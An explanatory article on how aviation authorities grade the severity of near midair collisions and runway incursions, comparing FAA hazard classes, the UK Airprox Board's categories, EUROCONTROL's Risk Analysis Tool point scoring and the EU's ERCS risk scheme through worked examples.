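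Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the totals depend on pilots' willingness to report and on how the FAA handles the reports. In the early 1980s, after dismissing most of its controllers during a strike, the agency cited a falling number of NMACs as evidence that the system had stayed safe. A consumer group then obtained the original field reports and found that many had never reached the database. Moore records that the FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

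The hazard classes showed that critical encounters involving commercial aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, which the totals did not show. The National Transportation Safety Board considered this increase especially significant because controllers were presumably directing those flights, and cited it in May 1987 when it urged the FAA to reduce traffic that summer.

According to NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near-misses at Reagan Airport* (2025), the FAA's database holds more than 8,700 reports, but Newsday reported in 2025 that the agency had not updated its records of NMAC investigations since 2021. Journalists still use the old classes for long-run comparisons. CBS News' *Nearly a quarter of all midair close calls over 34 years* counted 258 encounters between a military and a commercial aircraft from 1987 to 2021, of which 34, or 13 percent, were critically close.

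### ICAO's airprox classes and the UK Airprox Board

Most other countries grade airprox instead. ICAO defines an airprox as a situation in which safety may have been compromised, based on the aircraft's relative positions and speed as well as the distance between them, but it sets no distance in feet. Every NMAC is an airprox, but an encounter between two airliners closing fast a mile apart could be an airprox without being an NMAC.

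ICAO has the investigator assign the degree of risk to one of four classes: risk of collision, safety not assured, no risk of collision, or risk not determined. National rules use the same names. COCESNA (2025), the Central American air navigation organisation, publishes them for pilots in its region.

The UK Airprox Board applies the classes to every airprox in British airspace. Its *Factsheet* describes a panel of fifteen voting members, all experienced civilian or military pilots and controllers. The civil and military aviation authorities fund the Board equally. Airlines and the armed forces must report an airprox, while private pilots report voluntarily.

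The Board's inspectors assemble the pilots' accounts, radar analysis and any outside investigation into a case file. At a monthly meeting, the panel decides how well each safeguard worked, what contributed to the event and how great the risk of collision was, but it does not assign blame. The people involved then receive the report and can correct factual errors before the Board publishes it without names.

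ICAO's class definitions are short, so the UK Airprox Board gives its members a "word picture" of each category. The comparison below paraphrases the Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019).

| Category | ICAO's definition | The Board's word picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | A serious risk of collision existed | Separation was at the bare minimum, or providence played a major part in preventing a collision; the pilots were unaware or could not act in time to make a real difference |
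| B | The safety of the aircraft may have been compromised | Chance, misjudgement or inaction left margins much reduced, or last-minute action averted a likely collision |
| C | No risk existed, or somebody averted it | Safety was degraded, but luck or early enough action kept the aircraft from coming close |
| D | The evidence does not allow a decision | Same as ICAO |
| E | None | The event was benign and normal safety standards applied |

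The Board calls categories A and B "risk-bearing". It added E in 2011 to separate harmless sightings from events that degraded safety but carried no risk of collision. The letters do not mean the same thing in every scheme. In Britain an E marks a harmless event, but FAA inspectors use it when the risk is unknown.

ICAO's definition of C is ambiguous. A pilot who swerves at the last second has also "averted" a risk, so a panel that read the definition literally could grade the incident as no risk of collision. The Board resolves this by timing, placing early action in C and last-minute action in B.

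Luck appears in the descriptions of categories A, B and C, so luck alone does not determine the category, which still depends largely on how close the aircraft came. Two aircraft whose pilots never saw each other may belong in A if they passed within a wingspan, and in C if they happened to pass half a mile apart.

Under these descriptions, the New York jet and glider would probably be a B, provided the descent materially increased the separation. If the pilot had really seen the glider only 200 feet ahead, A would fit better. The JFK helicopter would be a C or an E, depending on whether the panel thought safety had been degraded at all.

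### Nine barriers

The panel also assesses nine barriers against midair collision, some operated by controllers and some by pilots. They include the electronic warning systems aboard aircraft and "see-and-avoid", the pilots' ability to spot other traffic and keep clear of it. According to the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment*, members have judged each barrier since 2019 on its provision (how far it was available) and its application (how well people used it). Results are coloured green for fully effective, yellow for partially effective and red for ineffective.

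The panel can rate a barrier green, meaning fully effective, even if it is only partly available. For example, when only one of two aircraft carries a collision warning system, the barrier is partly available, but it still gets a green rating if a warning leads that aircraft's pilot to turn away in good time.

Each barrier also has a weight, shown as the length of its bar on a chart. A group of experienced pilots and controllers chose the weights by judgement. See-and-avoid has 5 percent of the total in controlled airspace and 20 percent in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots depend on it more. The weights are the same in every case, so they can fit an individual event badly. The jet met the glider in Class E, which formally counts as controlled airspace, so the British weights would give see-and-avoid only 5 percent of the total, although it was the only barrier that worked.

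The panel chooses the risk category separately, not by adding up the bars. The barrier assessment shows which protections failed, and the category letter shows how close that failure came to causing a collision. The Board changed its method in 2017 and again in 2019, so it warns against directly comparing barrier results between those years.

### Risk of collision and risk from collision

Under the 2019 guidance, members choose a category by judging the "risk of collision, not risk from collision". They are to consider how likely the aircraft were to hit each other, not the harm a collision would have caused. Two single-seat gliders and two full airliners that pass in the same way therefore receive the same letter.

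One advantage of this restriction is that a category B always describes the same kind of encounter, whoever was aboard. But the grade alone doesn't justify dealing with airliners first. An authority with limited time has to account for the number of people at risk in some other way, such as by using the Board's separate tallies for commercial, military and private flying.

The guidance also tells members to "stick rigidly to what did happen". The Board added this instruction because the people involved in an airprox often invite the panel to imagine a worse or better outcome. ICAO's class definitions contain no such instruction, but all of them refer to the event as it occurred, describing a serious risk that "has existed" or safety that "may have been compromised". The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* repeats the principle for the public.

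### Can a panel do without counterfactuals?

A category A finding means there was a serious risk of collision, although none occurred. It is unclear whether a panel can reach that finding without considering what could have happened.

There is a good case for grading near midair collisions on what happened, without adding hypotheticals. Most of the description of category A consists of facts that members can check against the radar record and the pilots' statements: how far apart the aircraft were, whether either pilot knew about the other, and whether anyone acted in time. Members can judge from such facts that the risk was serious without working out exactly how the aircraft would have collided. If they could also ask what would have happened had a pilot been reading a map, or had there been haze, they could turn almost any encounter into a near disaster, and their grades would depend on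 how vividly they imagined it.

The counterargument is that the word pictures already contain counterfactuals. A manoeuvre "averted a likely collision" if the aircraft would probably have collided without it. It "materially increased separation" if the aircraft passed materially farther apart than they would have if the pilot had done nothing.

Two near midair collisions with the same miss distance can get different grades. In one hypothetical encounter, two light aircraft flying at 100 knots at the same altitude cross at right angles and miss by 150 feet, and neither pilot sees the other. In another, two aircraft meet head-on, one pilot dives, and they also miss by 150 feet. The word pictures point to an A for the crossing and a B for the dive, but to give the B, the panel must believe that the dive helped prevent a collision.

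The panel can estimate this by extending the tracks. Let *R* be the distance between the aircraft when the pilot first reacts, and *θ* the angle between the line joining them and the direction of their relative motion. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, they will pass at a distance of *R* × sin *θ*. If *R* is 1,700 feet and *θ* is zero, they collide. If *θ* is 5 degrees, they miss by about 148 feet without the dive, and the dive added almost nothing to the separation. A small error in reconstructing the tracks can therefore change whether the panel concludes that the pilot prevented a collision.

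The pilots in the unseen crossing took no action, so a counterfactual that removes their actions still ends in a 150-foot miss. The counterfactual has to change the timing instead. If the aircraft that crossed second had arrived about 1.3 seconds earlier, the two would have collided, with fatal results. The FAA's test for a potential event would miss this danger because it considers only the pilots' actions.

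One defense of the Board's rule is that members need not calculate any of this, because they can apply the word picture for A as a checklist and correctly identify the crossing. The checklist does work, but only because small differences matter when aircraft pass so close and unseen. The Board did the counterfactual reasoning when it wrote the checklist. The defense is weaker for category B, where members have to judge in each case whether a collision was likely.

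The rule is most defensible if it only limits which counterfactuals a panel may use. The guidance warns members against considering what might have happened "if such-and-such had also happened", and the word "also" suggests that this means extra events, such as a second aircraft or a distracted controller. Projecting the aircraft's actual tracks a few seconds forward adds no event. But the next sentence of the guidance bars speculation about any better or worse outcome. A member who followed that literally could not find that a collision had been likely, and would have to grade the encounter between the jet and the glider only on the 200 feet between them.

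## How are distance and control turned into a severity score?

Members of the UK Airprox Board weigh distance, luck and the pilots' actions together and then agree on a letter grade. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic control across Europe, developed a points system, the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT). Investigators assign points for how close two aircraft came and how fast they were closing, then add points for each failure to keep the situation under control. The total determines the severity class.

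EUROCONTROL's manual, *RAT Guidance Material* (2020), cites a 2019 European Union regulation that applies the RAT to losses of separation and runway incursions. The full point tables appear in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2014), which the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, wrote for national authorities and air traffic providers. EASA's *Maintenance of the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2015) proposed aligning the agency's text with changes that the RAT's user group had made. Most of the scoring is the same in the 2014 tables and the 2020 manual, but a few differences can move an event into another class.

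### Risk of collision

Investigators first score the separation at the closest point of approach as a percentage of the required minimum. They use the higher of the horizontal and vertical percentages, as ICAO does for achieved separation.

The next score is for the rate of closure. It uses the worse of the horizontal and vertical values, measured when the aircraft lose separation. At the closest point of approach the distance has stopped shrinking, so the rate there would be a poor measure of how fast the danger developed. If the aircraft are already diverging when they lose separation, the score is 0.

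| Separation achieved, as a share of the minimum | Points | Rate of closure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full minimum | 0 | None | 0 |
| Over 75% | 1 | Low: up to 85 knots or 1,000 feet per minute | 1 |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 3 | Medium: up to 205 knots or 2,000 feet per minute | 2 |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 7 | High: up to 700 knots or 4,000 feet per minute | 4 |
| 25% or less | 10 | Very high: faster than that | 5 |

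The scale does not distinguish between the closest encounters. Where the separation minima are 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, any two aircraft within 1.25 miles and 250 feet of each other score 10 for separation. Two airliners that pass a mile apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically get the same score as two that miss by 10 feet.

Runways have no separation minimum, so for an incursion the panel judges how much of the safety margin the parties lost, again from 0 to 10. The bands for closure rate are also lower. A rate is very high above 250 knots between two aircraft, or above 80 knots between an aircraft and a vehicle away from an active runway.

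### Controllability

Controllability measures how much controllers, pilots and warning systems, rather than luck, prevented a collision. The panel scores seven steps in the order they would normally happen.

Detection is whether the controller noticed the conflict in time to prevent the loss of separation. Planning and execution concern the first plan for resolving the conflict, and pilots can lose points for execution if they don't follow instructions. The ground alert is Short Term Conflict Alert or a similar system. Recovery begins when a controller or pilot realises that the aircraft have lost the required separation or are about to. The last two steps are the onboard alert, usually TCAS, and the pilots' response to it.

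| Step | Worked | Late or inadequate | Failed or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Planning | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Execution by the controller | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Execution by the pilots | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ground alert | 0 | – | 5 |
| Recovery by the controller | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Recovery by the pilots | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Onboard alert | 0 | – | 10 |
| Pilots' response to the alert | 0 | 10 | 15 |

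A step that does not apply scores 0. If a pilot climbs past the assigned altitude, for example, the controller had no chance to plan for it, so detection, planning and the controller's execution all score 0, and the error is scored under the pilot's execution. EUROCONTROL's scores for this error range from 1 point for a pilot who strays by up to 400 feet and corrects it unprompted to 10 for one who deliberately ignores the assigned altitude.

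If the controller does not detect the conflict, the panel must also score "no plan" and "no execution". A missed detection therefore adds 15 points, as many as the worst possible combination of distance and closure.

Investigators add the scores for distance and control. In EASA's table, a total of 0 to 9 is class E (no safety effect), 10 to 17 is C (significant incident), 18 to 30 is B (major incident), and anything higher than 31 is A (serious incident). D means "not determined". The FAA's runway categories reverse the meanings of D and E.

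### The same distances in four classes

The figures in this worked case come from two examples in EUROCONTROL's manual. The separation minima are 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. At their closest, two aircraft are 2.5 nautical miles apart horizontally (50 percent of the minimum) and 600 feet apart vertically (60 percent). Only the better percentage counts, so separation scores 3.

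When the aircraft lost separation, they were closing at 150 knots horizontally, which is medium, and 2,500 feet per minute vertically, which is high. The worse value counts, so closure scores 4. The total for risk of collision is 7 points. Suppose also that the control centre has no ground alert, which means the ground alert step scores 0.

| How the conflict unfolded | Control points | Total | Class |
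|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed it in time and handled it correctly | 0 | 7 | E |
| The controller had a good plan but carried it out inadequately | 3 | 10 | C |
| The controller noticed only after the loss of separation, so had no plan and carried nothing out, but then recovered correctly | 15 | 22 | B |
| The controller did not recover either, and the crews avoided the collision by following TCAS | 25 | 32 | A |

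The distances and closing speeds stay the same, so the encounter moves from the lowest class to the highest solely because of what the controller did.

In the first version, the aircraft lost separation although everyone acted correctly. This is possible because under EUROCONTROL's rules a plan can be correct even if the aircraft end up closer than the minimum separation, and EASA counts a conflict as detected when the controller saw it and decided to accept it.

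In the last version, TCAS adds nothing to the total because it worked and the crews followed its instructions. The RAT produces a separate score for the ground side, which adds 10 points when TCAS resolves the conflict, because controllers should have resolved it first. The ground score is therefore 42.

Small changes in scoring can decide the class. EASA's table scores any late detection as 3 points. EUROCONTROL's manual scores it as 1 if the controller noticed without help, 2 if a colleague, a pilot or an alarm prompted the controller, and 3 if a different controller had to find and solve the problem. If the controller in the example had noticed late but without help, and had handled everything else correctly, the total would be 10 under EASA's table (class C) but 8 under the manual (class E).

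EUROCONTROL allows a panel to take a point off the closure score if there is positive evidence that both pilots had each other in sight and could have acted independently. That would reduce the last version's score from 32 to 31. But EASA's class B ends at 30 and its class A starts "higher than 31", so an event with exactly 31 points has no class. EASA probably meant class A to begin at 31.

### Correcting for luck

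EUROCONTROL added controllability to adjust the proximity score for how much luck or providence had, in the manual's words, "saved the day". If controllers, pilots or equipment produced the gap between the aircraft, the system worked to some extent, however small the gap was, but if the tracks just happened not to meet, the next such encounter may end in a collision. Earlier EUROCONTROL guidance, *Harmonisation of Safety Occurrence Severity and Risk Assessment*, had a section on "the providence factor".

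Panels score control and treat its absence as a sign of luck, rather than scoring luck directly. This has a practical advantage over the UK Airprox Board's method, because recordings often show whether a controller noticed a conflict and gave an instruction, whereas nobody can observe luck.

Panels using the RAT still have to judge what would have happened without TCAS. Suppose a controller gives an instruction that would have resolved the conflict, but the crews correctly follow TCAS instead. EUROCONTROL tells panels not to penalise the controller for the TCAS rescue, because the instruction would have worked without it. In the example, if the panel also accepts the instruction as a correct recovery, the event scores 22 points and is a B. If the panel thinks the instruction came too late to help and scores no recovery, the event scores 32 points and is an A.

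Controllability contributes up to 80 points to the score and risk of collision only up to 15, so an event with perfect control can never score higher than a C, however close the aircraft came. Aircraft seldom come very close unless somebody makes a mistake, but the weighting still produces surprising rankings.

For example, a pilot climbs through an assigned altitude into the path of another aircraft. The two aircraft close very fast, both crews follow TCAS, and they miss by 100 feet. Separation scores 10, closure 5 and the pilot's execution at most 10. If the controller had no time to intervene and everyone recovered correctly, the total is at most 25, which is a B.

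For example, two jets at the same altitude might fly in opposite directions on parallel tracks 3.5 miles apart without the controller ever noticing. Their separation is 70 percent of the minimum, which scores 3, and their closing speed of 900 knots scores 5. Failing to detect the conflict adds 15, and making no attempt at recovery adds 10. The total is 33, which is graded A, although the jets would have passed more than 20,000 feet apart even if neither crew had changed course.

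This ranking has a reasonable defence. A controller who overlooked two jets closing at 900 knots on parallel tracks might have overlooked them just as easily if their tracks had met, and deserves no credit for the tracks being parallel. On that view, the A correctly records a complete loss of control, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the aircraft nearly hit each other.

EUROCONTROL expects some RAT scores to look wrong. Its manual describes the score as a starting point for discussion, not "the golden truth", and recommends that experienced investigators review it. They may record a different final result with their reasons, but EUROCONTROL wants this to be the exception. Frequent overrides would remove much of the consistency that the points were meant to provide.

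### How likely it is to happen again

Investigators using the RAT separately score repeatability, the likelihood that a similar event will happen again, and combine it with severity in a risk matrix. A high repeatability score does not raise the severity class.

To score repeatability, investigators look for procedures, equipment or staffing arrangements that were badly designed, badly implemented or missing. They also score individual errors, such as forgetting a check, and note whether conditions like fatigue or a poor workplace help explain them. Finally, they consider how ordinary the circumstances were, because normal methods and traffic will recur often, while the conditions during a hijacking or an industrial dispute may not.

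In the example, two class B events could therefore need different responses. If the controller missed the conflict because the display hid one of the aircraft, the same thing could happen on every shift until somebody fixes the display. A lapse of attention with no identifiable cause gives managers less to fix.

Investigators using the RAT grade an equipment failure by looking it up in a table that experts filled in beforehand. Losing all radio contact with aircraft across a whole area control centre is in the top class, AA, while losing it at one controller's position is a B. The class is the same whether traffic is heavy or light, because EUROCONTROL grades the worst credible effect of the failure. When two aircraft lose separation, the panel instead scores the encounter that took place.

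### When the evidence is missing

Panels often lack some of the facts, especially about what happened in the cockpit. The reliability factor measures how complete the evidence was. Separation has a weight of 20 percent, and closure and each of the seven control steps have 10 percent, for a total of 100. The panel leaves a step blank if it cannot find out what happened or cannot agree. A step that definitely did not apply scores 0 and still counts towards reliability.

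A blank adds no points, so poor records make an event look milder. EASA illustrates the problem with an event that scores 7 for risk of collision. The controller saw the conflict but planned and acted inadequately, which adds 6, and TCAS should have given an instruction but did not, which adds 10. The total is 23, which is a grade of B.

EASA then removes the evidence of when the controller detected the conflict, what the pilots did and whether TCAS should have responded. The known points add up to only 13, which would be a C, but the remaining evidence has a reliability of 60 percent. EASA requires class D, "not determined", for any event with a reliability below 70 percent, whatever its score.

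The rule applies even if the known facts already put an event in class A and further evidence could only add points. EASA accepts this because it wants gaps in the data to stay visible. As a result, someone who counts only class A events will miss very serious events with poor records.

A score can meet the 70 percent reliability threshold with most of the control points unassessed, because the reliability factor weights the criteria differently from the points. Execution, recovery and the pilots' response to TCAS make up 55 of the 80 control points but only 30 percent of the reliability factor. If a panel left all three blank and knew everything else, reliability would be exactly 70 percent, and EASA would accept the result. EUROCONTROL's manual is slightly stricter and recommends class D at 70 percent or below.

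### The FAA's Risk Analysis Process

The FAA adapted the RAT into its own Risk Analysis Process (RAP). *Risk Analysis Processes*, an FAA description of its safety monitoring tools, lists separate versions for incidents in the air, incidents on runways and taxiways, and failures of equipment and infrastructure. A panel used the airborne version if aircraft had kept less than 66 percent of the required separation, and the surface version if the parties came within 6,000 feet of each other.

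The original surface scoring gave 3 points to any separation between 400 and 6,000 feet, and it weighted some control steps, such as recovery, much more heavily than others. *Risk Analysis Process Tool for Surface Loss of Separation Events* (Chang, 2015) described a new version that MITRE, a research organisation working for the FAA, designed to reduce the bias these choices introduced.

Chang replaced the old distance bands with a scale derived from 287 past events. An event gets 10 points for separation if the parties came within 468 feet of each other, closer than in about 90 percent of those events, and 1 point if they stayed more than about 5,140 feet apart. The closure score for two aircraft works the same way, from 0 if they are diverging to 10 if they are closing at more than 252 feet per second.

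The closure bands for events involving vehicles or pedestrians are adjusted by hand. There were only 26 of these events, and their closure rates were higher, so a scale fitted in the same way could have given them fewer points than two aircraft closing at the same speed. Chang considered them more dangerous than events between two aircraft, because two flight crews have more control over avoiding a collision. At 150 feet per second, an aircraft and a vehicle score 8, and two aircraft score 6.

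To score controllability, the panel lists the controls available in the event, including runway lights, signs, and the actions of controllers and pilots. A control that failed completely counts as 1, and one that failed partially counts as ½. The panel divides the total by the number of controls in place and converts the resulting percentage to a score from 0 to 50. Bad weather can add up to 10 points, based on visibility ratings from ICAO's runway incursion calculator.

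The Sydney incursion can serve as a rough example. The 390 feet between the aircraft would score 10, and the Dash 8's speed of 88 knots, about 149 feet per second, would score 6. If ten controls were in place, and two failed completely and three partly (these counts are invented), the failure rate would be (2 + 1.5) ÷ 10, or 35 percent, which scores 20. The total of 36 falls in the third of five severity columns. The incursion would reach the fourth only if the failure rate were above 60 percent. The fifth column is only for actual collisions.

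The new distance scale is less arbitrary, but it ranks events against each other instead of measuring danger. About 97.5 percent of the 287 events were Category C incursions, so the scale mostly compares an event with other minor ones. A separation of 2,000 feet scores 7 out of 10, although the FAA's incursion team would probably grade such an event C.

Equal weighting is also a judgement, because it gives a faulty sign the same weight as a controller who never noticed the conflict. Chang acknowledged that weights drawn from data would make the score more accurate, and suggested using simulations to estimate how much each control matters.

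Chang tested the new scoring on 167 events that panels had already scored, leaving out weather and the added controls. The risk level changed in 26 of them, never by more than two levels, and the FAA's panel accepted the changes. The new version mostly agreed with the old one, but the test could not show which was more accurate, since nobody had an independent measure of how dangerous the events were.

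### Which tools are in use in 2026

The RAT is still in use. The website for TOKAI, EUROCONTROL's tool for investigating air traffic incidents, has a 2026 copyright date and still offers the RAT manual. Other methods also use RAT results. The *Composite Risk Index Methodology* estimates the risk in a country's airspace by combining the RAT severity of each reported occurrence with its probability. Authorities can convert RAT scores to the European risk scheme, which also grades the accident that might have happened.

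The FAA has moved away from the RAP. A presentation, FAA (2019), credited the older system with insights that led to changes in procedures for aircraft using runways in opposite directions and for converging runways. But it also included the objection that "compliance does not equal risk" and noted that the system detected only one type of event, needed a lot of human review and was hard to maintain.

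Like the runway categories, the RAP could miss dangerous encounters in which everyone had followed the rules. FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Quality Assurance* (2021), an order that first took effect in October 2020, abolished both the class of "risk analysis events" that had supplied the RAP's cases and the separation measure used to select them.

The FAA uses ARIA in their place, and ARIA also covers runways. Staff refer some of the events it flags to a Barrier Analysis Review, in which experts assess the severity, the likelihood and how well each barrier worked. Managers and the controllers' union can refer other events, and staff add some at random, which lets the FAA find risks that the software misses.

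The order was still in force in July 2026, when the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) listed it among the rules for collecting safety data. NATCA (2025), the controllers' union, also lists ARIA and the Barrier Analysis Review among current abbreviations. The FAA removed the order's appendix on barrier analysis in 2021 because the method was still evolving. The order contains no point table, so an outsider cannot recalculate the result of an American review from the order alone, but can recalculate a RAT score from the facts of an event.

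## What changes when a grade covers the accident that might have happened?

Neither the UK Airprox Board nor the RAT gives an encounter a more serious grade because more people were aboard. The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), defined in European law since 2021, does. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), a score addresses the safety risk of an event "and not its actual outcome". Assessors work out the worst accident the event was likely to lead to, and then how close the event came to it.

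The result is a letter for how bad the accident could have been and a digit for how close it came, such as X1. The letters run from X, the worst, through S, M, I and E to A, which means an accident was not likely at all. A is the mildest letter in the ERCS but the most serious class in the British, American and RAT schemes. Lower digits mean the event came closer to an accident, and 0 means the accident happened.

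The Commission, the member states and EASA had developed the method by May 2017, and EASA used it before it became law. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, EASA's 2018 safety review sorted accidents and serious incidents involving business aircraft into higher and lower ERCS scores. The regulation has applied since January 2021, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) did not require national authorities and EASA to score events with the method until January 1, 2023. Airlines and air traffic providers may use it or keep their own methods, as EASA (2024) explained in a webinar.

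### The letter: which accident, and how many deaths

Assessors first choose the type of accident that the event was most likely to become. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* lists ten types, including a collision in the air, a collision on a runway, running off a runway, fire, and flying into terrain. Assessors then estimate how many people could have died, mainly from the size of the aircraft.

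| Letter | Possible deaths | What usually puts an event here | Value relative to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | An aircraft for more than 100 passengers, or any aircraft over a heavily populated or high-risk area | 1 |
| S | 20 to 100 | An aircraft for 20 to 100 passengers | 0.5 |
| M | 2 to 19 | A certified aircraft for up to 19 passengers | 0.1 |
| I | 1 | An aircraft outside EASA's certification rules | 0.01 |
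| E | None, injuries only | – | 0.001 |

A near collision gets an X if even one large aircraft is involved, so one between an airliner and a van gets the same letter as one between two airliners. The rule counts potential passengers and treats a cargo aircraft like a passenger aircraft of equivalent size, so a large freighter with two pilots aboard also gets an X. A near collision between two light aircraft gets an M over farmland but an X over a city centre, because people on the ground could die. The Commission's definition of a high-risk area includes the surroundings of nuclear and chemical plants.

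The type of accident that might have happened can limit the severity letter. EASA's table has no X for running off a runway, however large the aircraft. If an airliner brakes hard and swerves to avoid a vehicle, assessors who think a collision was the more likely accident choose X, while those who think the airliner was more likely to run off the runway can choose S at most.

### The digit: which barriers were left

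Assessors judge how close an event came to the accident by considering eight barriers in the order they would normally act. They first identify the stopping barrier, the one that kept the event from becoming the accident. They then decide which later barriers would still have been available and add the weights of those barriers to the weight of the stopping barrier. Earlier barriers add nothing to the sum because they did not stop the event. The score is half the sum, rounded up.

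The two columns on the right of this table show the result for a possible runway collision if all the later barriers remained.

| Barrier | Weight | Sum if this barrier stopped the event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 | 7 | 4 |
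| Warning systems | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Protections, including providence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low energy | 1 | Not applicable | – |

The low-energy barrier applies only to ground damage, running off a runway, and injuries.

A high total is bad in the RAT, which adds points for each failure, but good in the ERCS, which adds points for each protection that was left. The ERCS sum also leaves out distance, so two aircraft that miss by 10 feet can get the same score as two that miss by 1,000, provided the same barriers stopped both events and the same ones remained.

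ERCS gives a score of 1 whether a last-second swerve or pure luck prevented the collision. In other schemes, this difference affects the grade. It separates "potential" from "critical" in the FAA's old hazard classes, and it often decides between B and A in Britain. An authority that wants to know whether pilots or chance prevented its most serious potential collisions has to check which barrier the assessors marked as "stopped", because the ERCS score doesn't show this.

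### Two runway events, with large and small aircraft

Suppose an airliner is about to land when another taxis onto the runway. Nobody in the tower notices, and no alarm sounds. The landing crew sees the other aircraft at the last moment and goes around. Late recovery prevents the collision, and only protections remain. Each has a weight of 1, so the sum is 2, which gives a score of 1. Because a collision could have killed more than 100 people, the event is graded X1.

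Now suppose the controller notices the taxiing aircraft as it nears the runway and stops it in good time. Situational awareness stopped the event. The runway alarm, a late go-around and protections were all still available, so the sum is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, the score is 4 and the event is an X4.

If the same two events involve small aircraft carrying 2 to 19 people, only the letter changes.

| | Large airliners | Small aircraft |
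|---|---|---|
| Last-second go-around | X1, red, value 100,000 | M1, red, value 10,000 |
| Controller stops the aircraft early | X4, yellow, value 100 | M4, green, value 10 |

The colours indicate how urgently an authority should act. Red means high risk, yellow elevated risk and green low risk. Authorities can add up the numerical values of many events. For an event with the digit *n*, the value is *k* × 10^(6 − *n*), where *k* is the relative value of the letter in the first table. M4, for example, is 0.1 × 10² = 10. Red covers values of 5,000 or more, yellow 50 to 1,000, and green 10 or less.

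The Commission calls these values "risk magnitude" and does not explain how it chose them. They work much like expected deaths. The values for X, S, M and I are in the ratio 100 : 50 : 10 : 1, which roughly matches the number of people who could die. Each increase of one in the digit divides the value by ten, as if the accident became ten times less likely. Since 0 stands for an accident that happened, the values taken literally would mean that one in ten X1 events and one in 10,000 X4 events end in an accident. The Commission does not claim this, but adding the values together only makes sense if they are at least roughly proportional to risk.

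The digit therefore affects the value much more than the letter does in most comparisons. Replacing the airliners with small aircraft divides the value by 10, while replacing the early stop with the last-second go-around multiplies it by 1,000. If an authority adds up a year's events, one X1 counts as much as a thousand X4s.

### What assessors observe and what they imagine

Assessors have little freedom in imagining the accident that might have happened. They choose from ten accident types, and the size of the aircraft usually determines the number of deaths they assume. Two assessors working independently could look up the same aircraft and arrive at the same letter grade.

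Only part of the digit describes what happened, though it looks more factual because assessors derive it from barriers that worked or failed. To credit an alarm that never had to sound, they have to judge that it would have worked. Even to say that a barrier "stopped" the accident, they have to believe that the accident would have followed without it. EASA's slides put "measures" in quotation marks when describing how the scheme handles closeness.

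The Sydney incursion of July 2026 shows how much can depend on this judgement. Australia does not use the ERCS, but the facts fit its tables. The 737 had 154 people aboard, so the letter would be X. Both controllers saw the conflict and told the aircraft to stop, which assessors could count as the situational awareness barrier. The surveillance alarm had not sounded because the 737 had not crossed the line that triggers it, so they could count warnings, late recovery and protections as remaining barriers. The grade would then be X4, which is yellow and has a value of 100.

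They could also argue that by then the Dash 8 was already on the runway at high speed, and that the call to stop was a late recovery. That makes the incident an X1, red, with a value of 100,000. Both readings accept the same timeline, but their values differ a thousandfold because of how the assessors classify one radio call and whether they believe the alarm would have sounded in time. The Australian investigators' Category A fits the X1 better.

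Evidence about a barrier is often missing. In that case, the ERCS lets assessors record the barrier as "remaining assumed" or "failed assumed" instead of "remaining known" or "failed known". A barrier assumed to have remained gets its full weight, and one assumed to have failed gets none.

Suppose nobody can establish whether the alarm was working when the controller stopped the taxiing airliner early. If the assessors assume it was, the event stays an X4. If they assume it had failed, the sum drops from 7 to 4 and the score from 4 to 2, so the event becomes an X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. The code doesn't show whether the alarm had failed or the assessors only assumed it had.

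EUROCONTROL's RAT leaves an event "not determined" when too much evidence is missing, so users can see that the evidence was poor but get no grade. ERCS grades nearly every event, but users have to open the barrier assessment to see how much of a grade rests on assumption. The ERCS matrix has a column for events pending assessment, which appears to be the one that EASA values at 0. If so, a backlog of unscored events would make an authority's total look better than it is.

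### Converting RAT grades

Many European losses of separation and runway incursions already have a RAT class when they reach the national authority. The Commission's 2021 regulation lets authorities convert that class instead of scoring the event again. The RAT class becomes the digit of the score, and the event type and aircraft weight group determine the letter.

The conversion thus turns RAT severity into ERCS probability. The Commission explains in a footnote that RAT severity measures how bad an event was compared with other events, based on the defences. It doesn't include how many people could have died, so the conversion has to add that.

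The direct conversion works only for an event with an overall RAT class of A, B, C or E. An event that the RAT classes as D, "not determined", has no ERCS equivalent, although an assessor scoring it by hand could give it a digit by assuming the missing facts. Authorities also have to score an event by hand if they have only the ground score, which covers the air traffic service's side of the event. The regulation rules out any conversion for technical failures of air traffic equipment. It also allows direct conversion from ARMS-ERC, a method that an industry working group designed for airlines.

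A converted digit does not mean quite the same as one from the barrier table. The RAT includes distance and speed and penalises failures before the rescue, while the ERCS ignores all of these. EUROCONTROL's manual gives four versions of one encounter, in which the class went from C to E when the controller carried out the plan properly. Barrier scoring might put both the C and E versions at X4, if the controller's awareness is taken to have stopped the event each time, but the conversion starts from two different classes.

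The letter depends on how well the reporter coded the event. It can be assigned automatically only if the event type corresponds directly to one of the ten accident types. EASA told organisations in 2024 that reporters often get the event type wrong. For example, they use the air traffic management category for aircraft that strayed from their altitude even when controllers were not involved. That category is not one of the ten accident types, so an authority would have to choose the letter by hand.

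### Why Europe still counts RAT grades

The EU also runs a performance scheme for air traffic services, which monitors the rate of runway incursions and separation infringements "with a safety impact". According to SKYbrary's *Risk Assessment of Incidents and ATM Specific Occurrences*, last updated in October 2023, an event counts for an air traffic provider if its RAT ground class is A, B or C. The number of people aboard does not affect whether an event counts.

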